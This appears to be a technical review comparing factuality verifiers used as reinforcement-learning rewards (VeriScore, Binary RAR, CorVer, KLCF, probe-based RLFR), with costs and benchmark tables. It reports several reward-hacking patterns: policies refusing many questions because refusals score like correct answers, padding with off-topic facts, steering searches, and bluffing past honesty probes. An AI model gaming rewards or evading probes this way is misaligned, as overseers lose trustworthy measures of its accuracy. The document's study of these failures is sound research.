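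The relevance judge is Llama-3.1-8B, the model the policy started from, and it judges without evidence. It is not very independent of the policy, but it contributes at most 0.1 to the reward, and the search results still determine the factual part.

Chen and colleagues also tried running the verifier only before training. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, scored them with VeriScore and trained the policy to prefer the more precise answer in each pair. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same, but the win rate fell to 37.8%. They did not consider relevance when choosing the pairs, which probably explains part of the drop. This method also didn't save verdicts, since scoring ten answers to each of 4,000 prompts takes 40,000 verdicts.

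### Fetching the documents in advance

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) moved the web search to before training. Their prompts came from logged conversations with OpenAI's models, and each had a reference response. They used that response as a Google query, downloaded up to ten web pages and dropped the prompt if they found fewer than three.

During training, a keyword search over the saved pages picks the eight passages of up to 512 tokens each that best match the rollout. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, then checks the rollout against all eight passages for contradictions in one pass. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise. Chen, Asai and colleagues call this a Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR.

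For 16 rollouts with 23 claims each, VeriScore would run 368 web searches, while Binary RAR needs only one, made in advance. Binary RAR also reads the whole answer at once, which raised throughput to two to four times that of VeriScore.

The main loss is coverage, because the saved pages deal with whatever the reference response mentioned. If a rollout invents an award for a minor novelist, the saved pages probably won't contradict it, so the claim passes. VeriScore would have marked it as unsupported. This difference could affect many claims, because search results seldom contradict a false claim outright. In the medical test by Huang and colleagues, refutations alone caught only 17% of the errors.

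Binary RAR can still work with such a low detection rate because a single detected contradiction fails the whole answer, so answers with fewer false claims are more likely to pass. If the reader catches each false claim independently with probability q, an answer with k false claims passes with probability (1 − q)^k. The policy's biographies contained about 21 false claims on average before training and about 5 afterwards. At the medical detection rate of q = 0.17, the chance of passing would rise from 2% to 39%. This is a rough illustration, since the medical rate may not apply to biographies and the reader's misses are unlikely to be independent.

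With the all-or-nothing score, the policy also learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, because every reward is 0. If each answer has a 2% chance of passing, a group of 16 has only a 28% chance of containing at least one that passes.

The next table compares Binary RAR with VeriScore as rewards for training Qwen3-8B. PopQA has short questions, many about obscure subjects, and GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

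| | Original model | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| False claims, WildHallucinations | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The average share of false claims across the two long-form tests fell from 61.9% to 40.6% with the VeriScore reward and to 37.5% with Binary RAR. Nearly all of the difference between the two rewards comes from the biographies. The trained model's biographies had less than half as many claims (13.6 instead of 30.0) but almost the same number of correct ones (8.6 instead of 8.8).

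On short questions, much of the improvement comes from declining to answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer. After training, the model declined 55% of the PopQA questions. Correct answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18% of all questions. When told to guess, the model did as well as before, so training had not erased the facts.

The reward is no higher for a correct answer than for a refusal. The KL penalty, which the training objective subtracts when the policy moves away from the original model, keeps the policy from drifting toward refusals. In one experiment, the policy collapsed into very short, uninformative answers with a penalty weight of 0.001, but not with a weight of 0.003. Using a score from 0 to 10 from the same reader worked less well, because the policy learned which styles the reader scored highly.

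The drop in AlpacaEval results under the VeriScore reward resembles the padding problem. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the policy trained with this reward drifted towards irrelevant facts and safe generalities. A relevance term like the one in the previous experiments might have prevented some of this drift, so the comparison doesn't prove that a continuous reward is inferior.

*Only Say What You Know* uses both rewards as baselines for a different method and scores the trained models by VeriScore's combination of precision and recall. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training with the VeriScore reward, and 65.8 with Binary RAR. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. So whether these rewards help depends on the model and on whether the measure penalizes omissions.

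Binary RAR can still draw on some facts the policy lacks, but only for topics the saved pages cover. The policy can steer it more easily than VeriScore by moving to claims the pages don't mention. The model that reads the pages also belongs to the same family as the policy, so the two may misread a passage in similar ways.

### Counting how often names appear together

CorVer, the system introduced in *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), uses no reader model. It trains a policy to reason in a few sentences and then give a short answer. A 0.5-billion-parameter model extracts a subject, a relation and an object from each sentence, such as "Marie Curie", "was born in" and "Warsaw". CorVer discards the relation and counts how often the words of the subject and object appear close together in a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

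A sentence gets a reward of −0.2 if its count is zero, −0.1 if it is 1 to 4, 0 if it is 5 to 19, and +0.1 if it is 20 or more. The reward is also 0 if the extractor finds no usable pair. CorVer adds these sentence rewards to a reward for matching the known answer and another for correct formatting. The lookups are fast. The index CorVer uses can answer a simpler kind of count query in about 20 milliseconds, even on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

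Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand to test whether the counts predict correctness. Of the sentences with a count of zero, which receive the lowest reward, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more, which receive the highest.

Even with this rough signal, CorVer had the highest accuracy in 17 of the 20 combinations of four models and five question-answering benchmarks. On the two Qwen3 models, it averaged 35.5%, against 32.0% for the best competing method, FSPO, which uses a small neural model to check each sentence against evidence. Training took 1 hour 49 minutes with CorVer and just over 10 hours with FSPO. The two competing methods that compute rewards locally took 5.5 and 7.8 times as long as CorVer. The largest speedup the paper reports, 10.4 times, is over a method that spends part of its time waiting for a remote judge.

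On Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy was 30.3% before training. Training raised it to 32.5% without the answer reward, 32.6% without the corpus reward, and 37.7% with both. The corpus reward therefore works best as a supplement to known answers, which rarely exist for long, open-ended questions.

Co-occurrence counts cannot show how two things are related. Marie Curie worked in Paris, so the false claim "Marie Curie was born in Paris" also gets a high count. A sentence that denies a connection gets the same count as one that asserts it.

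In the earlier example of the engraver, the policy has to supply a birth year. If Wikipedia mentions the right year once near the engraver's name, a rollout with that year scores −0.1, while one with a year that never appears there scores −0.2. Group-relative scoring would then favour the right year, which a closed-book model could not do. But the year of death would score as high as the year of birth, and if Wikipedia has no article on the engraver, all the years may tie at −0.2.

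Fan and colleagues argue that a count doesn't depend on a model's memory, whereas a language-model judge may be missing the same facts as the policy. This is a good reason to prefer counts to a judge without evidence, but it doesn't explain why CorVer outperforms FSPO, whose verifier also reads evidence.

The counts contain facts the policy may lack, but their errors are probably correlated with the policy's. A language model trained on Wikipedia tends to associate names that often appear together there. When it gets a birthplace wrong, it may well choose a city where the person lived, an error that co-occurrence counts would reward. The policy can also raise its score by writing about familiar pairs. Fan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes began to get questions wrong because well-known background material distracted it from the requested fact.

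### Training a small model to read the search results

Another way to cut the cost is to keep searching during training but distil the model that reads the results. Rajendhran and colleagues did this with VeriFastScore, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The system uses each sentence of the answer as a Google query, which takes 14 searches instead of 23, and joins the snippets into one text of about 4,000 tokens. The model reads this text with the answer and, in a single pass, lists the claims and marks each as supported or unsupported.

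The labels came from running VeriScore on about 9,000 training answers. Training on these labels seems necessary for the task. When GPT-4o was prompted with three examples, its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's, compared with 0.80 for VeriFastScore.

Rajendhran and colleagues report that the new system is 6.6 times as fast overall. Their average times give a smaller figure:

| | Retrieval | Model calls | Total | Retrieval's share |
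|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 21.4 s | 83.0 s | 104.4 s | 20% |
| VeriFastScore | 13.5 s | 9.5 s | 23.0 s | 59% |
| Speedup | 1.6× | 8.7× | 4.5× | |

The reported speedups are 1.9x for retrieval, 9.9x for the model calls and 6.6x overall. These may be averages of the speedup on each answer, which can differ from the ratio of the average times. The ratio of the average times is the right figure for estimating how long a large batch will take.

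Retrieval now takes more than half of the time. Even if the model read the snippets instantly, each answer would still take 13.5 seconds, so faster reading alone could not raise the total speedup above 7.7 times. Running the searches concurrently, as in the parallel version of VeriScore, is now a better way to save time. Waiting for a search engine also doesn't occupy a GPU.

VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label and 17.6% with a different label, and left out 15%. Averaging over an answer partly cancels these errors, so the two methods agree better on scores for whole answers than on verdicts for individual claims. The errors would affect a reward for each claim more than a reward for the whole answer.

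In a manual check of 401 claims from 21 answers, 8.5% of the labels did not match the evidence. About three-quarters of these mistakes, or about 6.5% of all claims, were false "supported" labels, often because a snippet concerned a similar name or a different period. These figures don't count errors in the snippets themselves. The model missed some claims in about six of the answers, and in half of those it listed claims only from the last few sentences. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern is real, a policy could learn to put its doubtful claims at the beginning.

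The way the labels were made also poses a risk to independence. VeriScore had searched for each claim separately, and only 17% of the pages it found also appeared in the searches by sentence. In the second stage of training, 40% of the examples paired VeriScore's labels with results from the sentence searches. Some claims must have been labeled "supported" when nothing in the text shown to the model supported them. Such examples teach the model to judge from memory and accept claims that sound plausible. A developer can test for this by replacing the search results with those for an unrelated answer. If the model still labels most of the same claims "supported", it is making little use of the evidence.

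Reinforcement learning needs only a number, so Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a score without listing claims. It was 75% accurate on the training data but 45% accurate on the test data, and they abandoned it. They consider the main version rather slow for use as a reward because it has to write out every claim.

### Checking answers against a prepared list of facts

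*An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moves the search out of the scoring step by turning the evidence into a rubric. For each question, a program searches a corpus or the web, rewrites the query using what it finds, and searches again until it finds nothing new. A large language model then extracts short factual statements that a good answer should contain and labels each one vital (weight 1) or useful (weight 0.5).

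Ma and colleagues' verifier, Search-Gen-V, has 4 billion parameters. It reads an answer paragraph by paragraph and classifies each statement on a list as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. The reward is the weighted share of the list that the answer covers. They trained the verifier on labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model. On a validation set, its F1 score against those labels was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a similar model without the training and 0.74 for a model with 235 billion parameters. On long research reports, Search-Gen-V scored 0.57 and the 235-billion-parameter model scored 0.61.

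Scoring is fast, but preparing the list takes one to two hours per question. In that time, the original VeriScore could check 36 to 72 answers one at a time. The preparation therefore saves time only if the developer samples many rollouts for each question or reuses the questions in later runs. Chen and colleagues' run, with four rollouts per prompt, would have been far too short for the preparation to save time.

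The reward also differs from VeriScore's because it counts only the listed facts that an answer contains. If two answers each cover eight of ten equally weighted facts, both score 0.8, even if one of them adds twenty false claims. Ma and colleagues describe the scheme as resistant to gaming, but they haven't yet used it to train a policy, and nothing in the formula discourages false additions. Adding a precision check would discourage them, but it would bring back some of the searching.

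A prepared list resists one kind of steering better than a live search, because the policy cannot influence which facts the verifier looks for. Off-topic facts raised VeriScore's precision in the Leon Wildes example, so a policy could gain by changing the subject, but they would not raise this reward.

### Faithful to the text, or true

A claim is faithful to a text if it follows from that text, and true if it matches the world. A reader model trained on search results learns to judge faithfulness, so its judgments are a guide to truth only to the extent that the retrieved text is correct and relevant.

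Suppose a search for the engraver returns a page about another person with the same name, born in 1851. A reader that scores rollouts by their faithfulness to the page would reward one that wrongly gives 1851 and reject one that gives the correct birth year from the policy's memory. A better reader would make both mistakes more consistently, so distilling the reader well doesn't correct this kind of error.

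*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERITAS, a method for training a policy that runs its own searches while answering. VERITAS rewards the policy when its reasoning after a search makes proper use of the passages it has just retrieved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 24,000 training examples, which the researchers used to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model agreed with Claude on 90% of held-out examples. On 100 examples that one of the researchers labelled by hand, the reward model was right on 91 and Claude on 85, though the sample is too small to show that the reward model is better.

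This requires no extra retrieval, because the reward model reads the evidence the policy has already retrieved. But the policy chooses the queries, so it has some control over what the reward model reads. A policy that searched for pages agreeing with its first guess could give an answer that is faithful to those pages even if the guess was wrong.

Zhou and colleagues therefore kept a separate reward for matching the known answer and gave it a weight of 1, compared with 0.05 for faithfulness. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and three further runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%. Measured faithfulness rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

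When the researchers applied the faithfulness reward from the first step instead of phasing it in after one pass through the data, faithfulness rose to 0.77 but accuracy was only 43.3%. Giving the reward a weight above 0.05 also lowered accuracy. The policy had become better at following its sources without getting more questions right, and the researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers.

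For long answers, where no such key exists, a developer can have people check a sample of claims against better sources than search snippets. The sample should include claims that the reader accepted. Checking the reader only against the snippets would again measure its faithfulness to them.

### When to keep the evidence

A distilled model that works without evidence should be compared with the fastest verifier that still uses evidence. In the earlier example of 256,000 rollouts, VeriScore needed about 7,100 hours. A verifier like VeriFastScore, which still reads evidence, would need about 1,640 hours at 23 seconds per answer, plus 278 hours to collect 10,000 labels. A distilled model without evidence would need 71 hours plus the same 278. Its total is about a fifth of the time for the VeriFastScore-like verifier and about a twentieth of the time for VeriScore.

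Much of the remaining difference is waiting time, since 960 of the 1,640 hours go to retrieval, which can overlap with other work. The search fees for the whole run would be about $2,700, a modest price for many developers for a reward that can distinguish the engraver's real birth year from seven wrong ones.

A developer should remove the evidence only if all of these conditions hold:

1. **Verification still delays training after the cheaper options.** With 256 rollouts per step, 23 seconds per verdict and two minutes for the rest of the step, the verifier keeps up if it can handle 49 answers at once. Once it keeps up, a faster reward model no longer shortens training, though it would still free some GPUs.
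2. **The run is long enough to repay the labels.** The run by Chen and colleagues would hardly have done so.
3. **The evidence rarely changes the verdict.** The developer can score several hundred of the policy's claims with and without search results and compare both sets of verdicts with careful human labels. Famous and obscure subjects need separate results, because a good average can hide a complete failure on the obscure ones.

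If the third condition holds only for some kinds of claim, the developer can drop the search for those and keep it for the rest, such as claims about dates or little-known people.

These savings don't carry over to verifiers that run experiments. There the measurement is the expensive part, and no cheaper reader can shorten it.

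## Distilled models that judge claims from memory

Two research teams have trained policies with distilled models that judge claims without search results. Baidu's team fine-tuned a language model to score claims, and Goodfire's trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations. Each team took its labels from a verifier that could consult outside evidence. Each also built its judge from the policy's initial weights, so the judge may reward the policy's own mistakes.

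### KLCF: searching before training starts

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLCF, a method that does all its searching before reinforcement learning begins. In the main experiments, the base model, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-14B, answers each of about 13,000 prompts eight times, at a high sampling temperature so that the answers vary. A second model splits the answers into claims. For each claim, a program retrieves ten documents from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

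Li and colleagues use these labels to build a checklist for each prompt and to train a truthfulness model. For the checklist, they pool the supported claims from all eight answers and remove duplicates and unimportant details, which leaves about 11 of 38 claims for a typical prompt. The truthfulness model is a copy of the base model fine-tuned to tell supported claims from refuted ones without seeing any evidence.

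Of roughly 693,000 labeled claims, Wikipedia supported 80% and refuted 4%, and 17% lacked enough information. Li and colleagues left the last group out of the truthfulness model's training data. They duplicated the refuted claims and sampled from the supported ones to get two supported claims for each refuted one.

On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, the truthfulness model was right 83.5% of the time. The base model reached 81.0% without fine-tuning, using a few examples in its prompt, so it already had most of the ability. This accuracy is less useful when false claims are rare, as in the original data, where about 5% of the claims with a definite label were false. If the model errs equally often on true and false claims, only about one in five of the claims it rejects in that data would be false.

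### What the KLCF reward pays for

During training, another fine-tuned model compares each answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward has three factual parts:

R_recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

R_precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

R_truth = average truthfulness score of the answer's claims

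R_precision is 0 if the answer touches no item on the checklist, and R_truth is 0 if the answer makes no claims. The full reward is

R = κ R_recall + γ R_precision + μ R_truth + 0.1 R_general + R_length + R_format

The weights κ, γ and μ add up to 1. R_general comes from an ordinary preference model and stands for readability. R_length is 0 up to 850 tokens, then falls steadily to −1 at 2,048 tokens. R_format is −1 for a badly formatted answer and 0 otherwise.

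Suppose an answer agrees with six of eleven checklist items, contradicts one and omits four, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.9. With the weights that worked best (¼, ¼ and ½), the factual parts of the reward add up to 0.80. Removing the contradicting claim raises the total to about 0.84, and correcting it gives about 0.86. The policy is therefore rewarded for omitting a point it would get wrong, and rewarded more for getting it right.

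Used alone, the truthfulness term rewards short answers. If an answer has N claims with an average score of a, adding a claim with score s changes the average by (s − a)/(N + 1). A new claim raises the average only if it scores above a, so the highest-scoring answer would be a single very safe claim. The checklist counteracts this. In the example, stating one more checklist fact adds about 0.027 to the reward through recall and precision. If the answer has 20 claims and the truthfulness model gives the new one only 0.3, the truthfulness term falls by 0.014, so stating the fact still increases the total reward.

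KLCF therefore judges only partly from memory, because its checklist stores verdicts based on outside evidence and can override the truthfulness model on the training prompts. Suppose the base model gives the right birth year for the obscure engraver in one of its eight answers and Wikipedia confirms it. The right year can then go on the checklist, and the reward can distinguish it from the seven wrong ones. A model that gives the right year one time in eight has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in eight tries, since 1 − (7/8)^8 = 0.66. If the base model never gives the right year, or Wikipedia doesn't include it, the truthfulness model has to judge the claim alone.

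The truthfulness model may also have memorized some verdicts, because its training claims came from the same prompts that Li and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. It would lose that advantage on new prompts.

### Results, and a comparison with a reward that uses evidence

The ablations show the effect of each part. FActScore is an older measure that splits biographies into small facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. LongWiki tests long answers on Wikipedia topics. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on LongFact, a set of prompts for detailed factual answers.

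| Weights (recall, precision, truth) | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 (checklist only) | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 55.7% | 69.5% | 49.0% | 96.4% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 (truthfulness only) | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

When rewarded with the checklist alone, the policy wrote more without becoming more accurate. The truthfulness model alone made it far more accurate, but it wrote much less, as expected from the averaging argument. The labels seem to have helped, since FActScore reached only 52.0% when Li and colleagues used no labels and instead rewarded the policy's own estimate of whether its claims were true.

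They compared KLCF with a reward that uses retrieved evidence to calculate FActScore directly for every rollout. The table gives F1 scores on the three benchmarks other than FActScore. Factory is a set of difficult, human-checked prompts. The second starting model is Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 outputs.

| Starting model and reward | FActScore | LongWiki | LongFact | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
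| Base model, FActScore reward | 54.8% | 0.538 | 0.663 | 0.278 |
| Base model, KLCF | 61.2% | 0.568 | 0.733 | 0.309 |
| Fine-tuned model, FActScore reward | 57.6% | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.184 |
| Fine-tuned model, FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuned model, KLCF | 55.7% | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.242 |

KLCF beats the plain FActScore reward on nearly every entry, but the comparison is uneven because FActScore measures only precision, while KLCF also rewards coverage. When Li and colleagues added a bonus for the number of claims to the FActScore reward, most of the gap closed, and the two methods scored almost the same on LongFact and Factory. KLCF therefore seems to have roughly matched an evidence-based reward without any searching during training.

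Several things make the absolute gains uncertain. Qwen2.5-72B labelled the training claims and also judged the claims in the final tests, so a systematic error in its judgments would look like an improvement. Answers also grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during training, and longer answers raise recall almost automatically. By the end, the truthfulness model gave the policy's claims an average score of about 0.95, while the external verifier supported only 70% of its claims on LongFact and 55% on LongWiki. The test prompts differ from the training prompts, which explains some of this gap. The tests also count claims with too little evidence as unsupported, and the truthfulness model was not trained on such claims.

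Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give a more general reason for caution. They tried to reproduce five other methods for training factual models, including the one by Chen and colleagues that used VeriScore as a reward. None reproduced in full, and on a common benchmark none gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. They used smaller training budgets than the original papers, with a tenth of the published steps for Chen and colleagues' method, so their results don't show that the methods fail. But they found that the choice of evidence affected scores more than the choice of method. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 percentage points. KLCF's scores also depend on such choices.

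Li and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B about the lawyer Amal Clooney before and after KLCF training, without access to sources either time. Before training, it gave her birthday as 18 April 1978 and said she had studied at Columbia. Afterward, it gave the correct date, 3 February, and the correct university, New York University. This is the kind of improvement the method aims for, though a single pair of answers could be luck.

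### Time per step

Li and colleagues report that computing the KLCF reward takes 127 seconds per training step, against 1,056 seconds for FActScore, and call this a 5.4-fold reduction. The two times actually give a ratio of 8.3. The figure of 5.4 fits the whole step, which also includes 35 seconds to generate the rollouts and about 50 seconds for other work:

| | KLCF | FActScore reward | Ratio |
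|---|---|---|---|
| Reward computation | 127 s | 1,056 s | 8.3 |
| Whole training step | 212 s | 1,141 s | 5.4 |

The relevant number for a developer planning a run is 5.4. Even without search, computing the reward takes 60% of each step, because language models still extract the claims, compare them with the checklist and score them.

The preparation takes about 20 hours on four GPUs. Each step saves 929 seconds, so a run makes up the preparation's elapsed time after about 78 steps. Li and colleagues state that a 100-step run saves 25.8 hours, but subtracting the preparation time leaves a net saving of only about six hours. Their settings imply runs of roughly 400 steps, which would save more than 80 hours net. Later runs can reuse the checklists, although a checklist made from one model's answers reflects what that model can produce and may suit another model less well.

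### The argument for tying the reward to the base model

Li and colleagues deliberately built the reward around the base model's knowledge. They distinguish the knowledge stored in a model from its output, which may omit facts the model could have stated and include claims for which it has no basis. They aim to make the policy's output include more of those facts and fewer of those claims, without teaching it any new facts.

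The argument rests on the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out knowledge a model acquired in pretraining. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) supports this view. It rewarded models for answering simple factual questions correctly and forbade intermediate reasoning, so that better scores would reflect better recall. It attributes the improvement mainly to recall of facts already in the weights. The result shows that policies can learn to retrieve more of what they know, but the reward came from known answers, so it doesn't show that a judge without evidence can teach them to do this.

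If the policy can't learn many new facts this way, rewarding it for facts outside its knowledge mainly reinforces lucky guesses. Some methods apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning. FLAME, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual questions because training on unfamiliar facts can encourage it to make things up.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy gains no knowledge that the base model lacks, and that the reward may reinforce the base model's mistakes. They describe this as a trade-off between honesty and correctness. To partly address it, they train the truthfulness model on verdicts from Wikipedia, so that it reflects more than the base model's confidence.

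### Reading activations instead of asking for a verdict

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's starting model more directly. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a claim is false. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire applied their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), to Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google.

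The teacher is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. It marked every checkable detail in about 77,000 long answers from Gemma and looked each one up on the web. It checked each detail twice, and Prasad and colleagues kept a definite verdict only if the two checks agreed. Of nearly five million details, 65% were supported, 23% were not and 12% remained undecided.

They then showed Gemma each of the 1.14 million unsupported details, told it that a grader had flagged the detail, and asked it to keep, correct or retract the claim. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search. Gemma was poor at this before training. It kept 39% of the false claims, and only 14.7% of its attempted corrections fixed the error, though 69% of its retractions were good.

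Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels. The first finds the details in an answer, and the second estimates whether each detail is false. The third scores attempts to correct a detail, and the fourth scores attempts to retract one. In reinforcement learning, the first two probes flag a passage, the policy writes a correction or retraction, and the matching probe scores it. The reward is that score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the text is legible and whether it stays on topic. An extra term keeps the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions, because retractions are easier and the policy might otherwise stop attempting corrections.

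The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a similar reward to train a model that writes practice problems, explains that the policy can raise its score only by writing different text, because training does not change how the frozen copy processes that text. The policy could still find wording that misleads the probes.

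The probe that classifies details had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In use, about 85% of the details the probe flagged were false, but it flagged only 56% of the false ones. Unlike in validation, it was reading the trained policy's activations and working on passages marked by another probe instead of by Gemini. The results also depend on the threshold, which Prasad and colleagues fixed at 0.7 without tuning. A lower threshold would have caught more errors but raised more false alarms.

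### What the 58% reduction consists of

The headline result is that the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. The total has three parts:

- **10 percentage points** came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place.
- **35 points** came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer while the policy was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
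- **13 points** came from the corrections and retractions resolving the false claims they addressed.

Only the first part is a lasting change in how the policy answers on its own. The other two work only if the probes run whenever the model is in use, and the 58% also requires the policy to write 32 versions of each correction for the probes to choose from. Even without training, Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained policy reached with no corrections inserted.

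The 10 points do not seem to come from saying less. The trained policy's answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 for the original policy. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers in about half (50.9%) of 1,000 comparisons.

The probes caught 56% of all false claims. Of those, the policy fixed 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it replaced only about one in eight of all false claims with the right fact. The policy had no access to a source when it wrote these corrections, so the right facts must have been in its weights, or it must have been able to infer them.

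Gemini, with the same prompts and search tools, both supplied the labels and graded the final results, so the 58% measures agreement with Gemini. If Gemini tends to reject a certain kind of true claim, the probes learn to reject it too, and removing such claims improves the final score. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which guards against large errors but would probably miss a modest bias.

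Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064, while the probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less. These figures leave out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Checking five million details twice in batches of ten takes about a million calls with web search, and Gemini also graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions. The saving from a single run may not have covered the cost of this labelling, though later runs can reuse the probes. They don't show how many labels the probes needed, and far fewer might have been enough.

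### How a probe holds up during training

A policy might learn to make false statements that no longer look false to a probe. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) offer some evidence in *Honesty Is a Race*. They gave models logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from a set of rules, and used a reward that sometimes favored answering "yes" regardless of the correct answer. They fitted a probe before training and left it unchanged. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the probe still ranked true cases above false ones, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores had shifted, and at its original threshold the probe classified 55% to 98% of the false cases as true.

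So a probe that reads the trained policy may keep its ranking while its threshold becomes useless. Prasad and colleagues avoid this shift by running the reward probe on a frozen model. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite work by Fel and colleagues (2026), who found that a probe stays largely reliable when its score serves as a reward, as long as the optimizer cannot trace the score back through the probe to the policy's activations. These results are encouraging, but a logic puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, and a probe has less information to use when a claim concerns a fact the model never learned.

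*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a more cautious design. A frozen classifier uses attention features to penalize likely hallucinations, but the main reward still compares each answer with a known correct one. Where known answers exist, this comparison limits how much classifier errors can distort the policy's training.

### How well memory can judge claims

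*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It compares 18 methods on nine datasets, using three open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some methods use the probability that the model assigns to the claim's words, some train a classifier on the model's activations, and others ask the model whether the claim is true.

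Vazhentsev and colleagues' own method, INTRA, uses a set of probes. For each of the model's middle layers, it computes a weighted average of the activations over the claim's tokens and passes it to a linear classifier. A regression then combines the layers' scores. They trained INTRA only on claims from PopQA, a set of short questions about subjects of varying fame, and kept the test subjects and question templates separate from those in training.

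Averaged over the datasets and models, INTRA had an AUC of 73.3, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Asking the model directly gave 72.0, and adding five search snippets to the prompt raised that to 77.5. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 84.0 without search. INTRA took 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 950 for the prompt with snippets.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4.1 for comparison:

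| Claims | INTRA | Asked directly | Asked with snippets | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers by Llama (PopQA) | 89.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Long answers by Llama (WildHallucinations) | 73.5 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
| Long answers by Mistral (UHead) | 66.4 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 87.0 |
| Human claims in English (AVeriTeC) | 66.7 | 62.9 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| Human claims in 25 languages (X-Fact) | 57.1 | 51.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
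| Average of all nine datasets | 77.7 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 84.0 |

The search snippets helped on the two sets of human claims, but they made little difference or did slight harm on the other seven sets, whose claims were written by language models or from templates. The human claims come from professional fact-checking, where the answer often depends on a particular event. On the multilingual set of human claims, the small model with snippets beat GPT-4.1 by more than 10 points. Five snippets are weak evidence, so little can be concluded from these results about a verifier that reads whole pages. They suggest that a poor search can take 17 times as long as a probe and be no better.

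INTRA scored 16 to 32 points higher on PopQA, the source of its training data, than on the other four sets in the table. A probe's score on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge claims from a policy that has changed its subjects or style. The AUC of 0.94 that Prasad and colleagues report also comes from claims like those the probe was trained on.

Sharing weights with the model that wrote the claims did not visibly hurt performance. Llama wrote the PopQA answers, and INTRA scored 89.3 when it read Llama's activations, compared with 86.5 for Ministral-8B and 84.0 for Phi-4-mini. Activations can apparently contain signs of doubt that the model's answer doesn't show. Prasad and colleagues saw the same thing when they used probes to choose among 256 corrections. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's choices, which it made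 by rating the corrections in words.

### Obscure subjects and the source of the labels

Vazhentsev and colleagues also divided the PopQA claims into five groups by the subject's popularity. INTRA was the best method in all five. Methods based on the probability of the claim's words failed for the least popular subjects, where an unusual name is improbable whether or not the claim is true.

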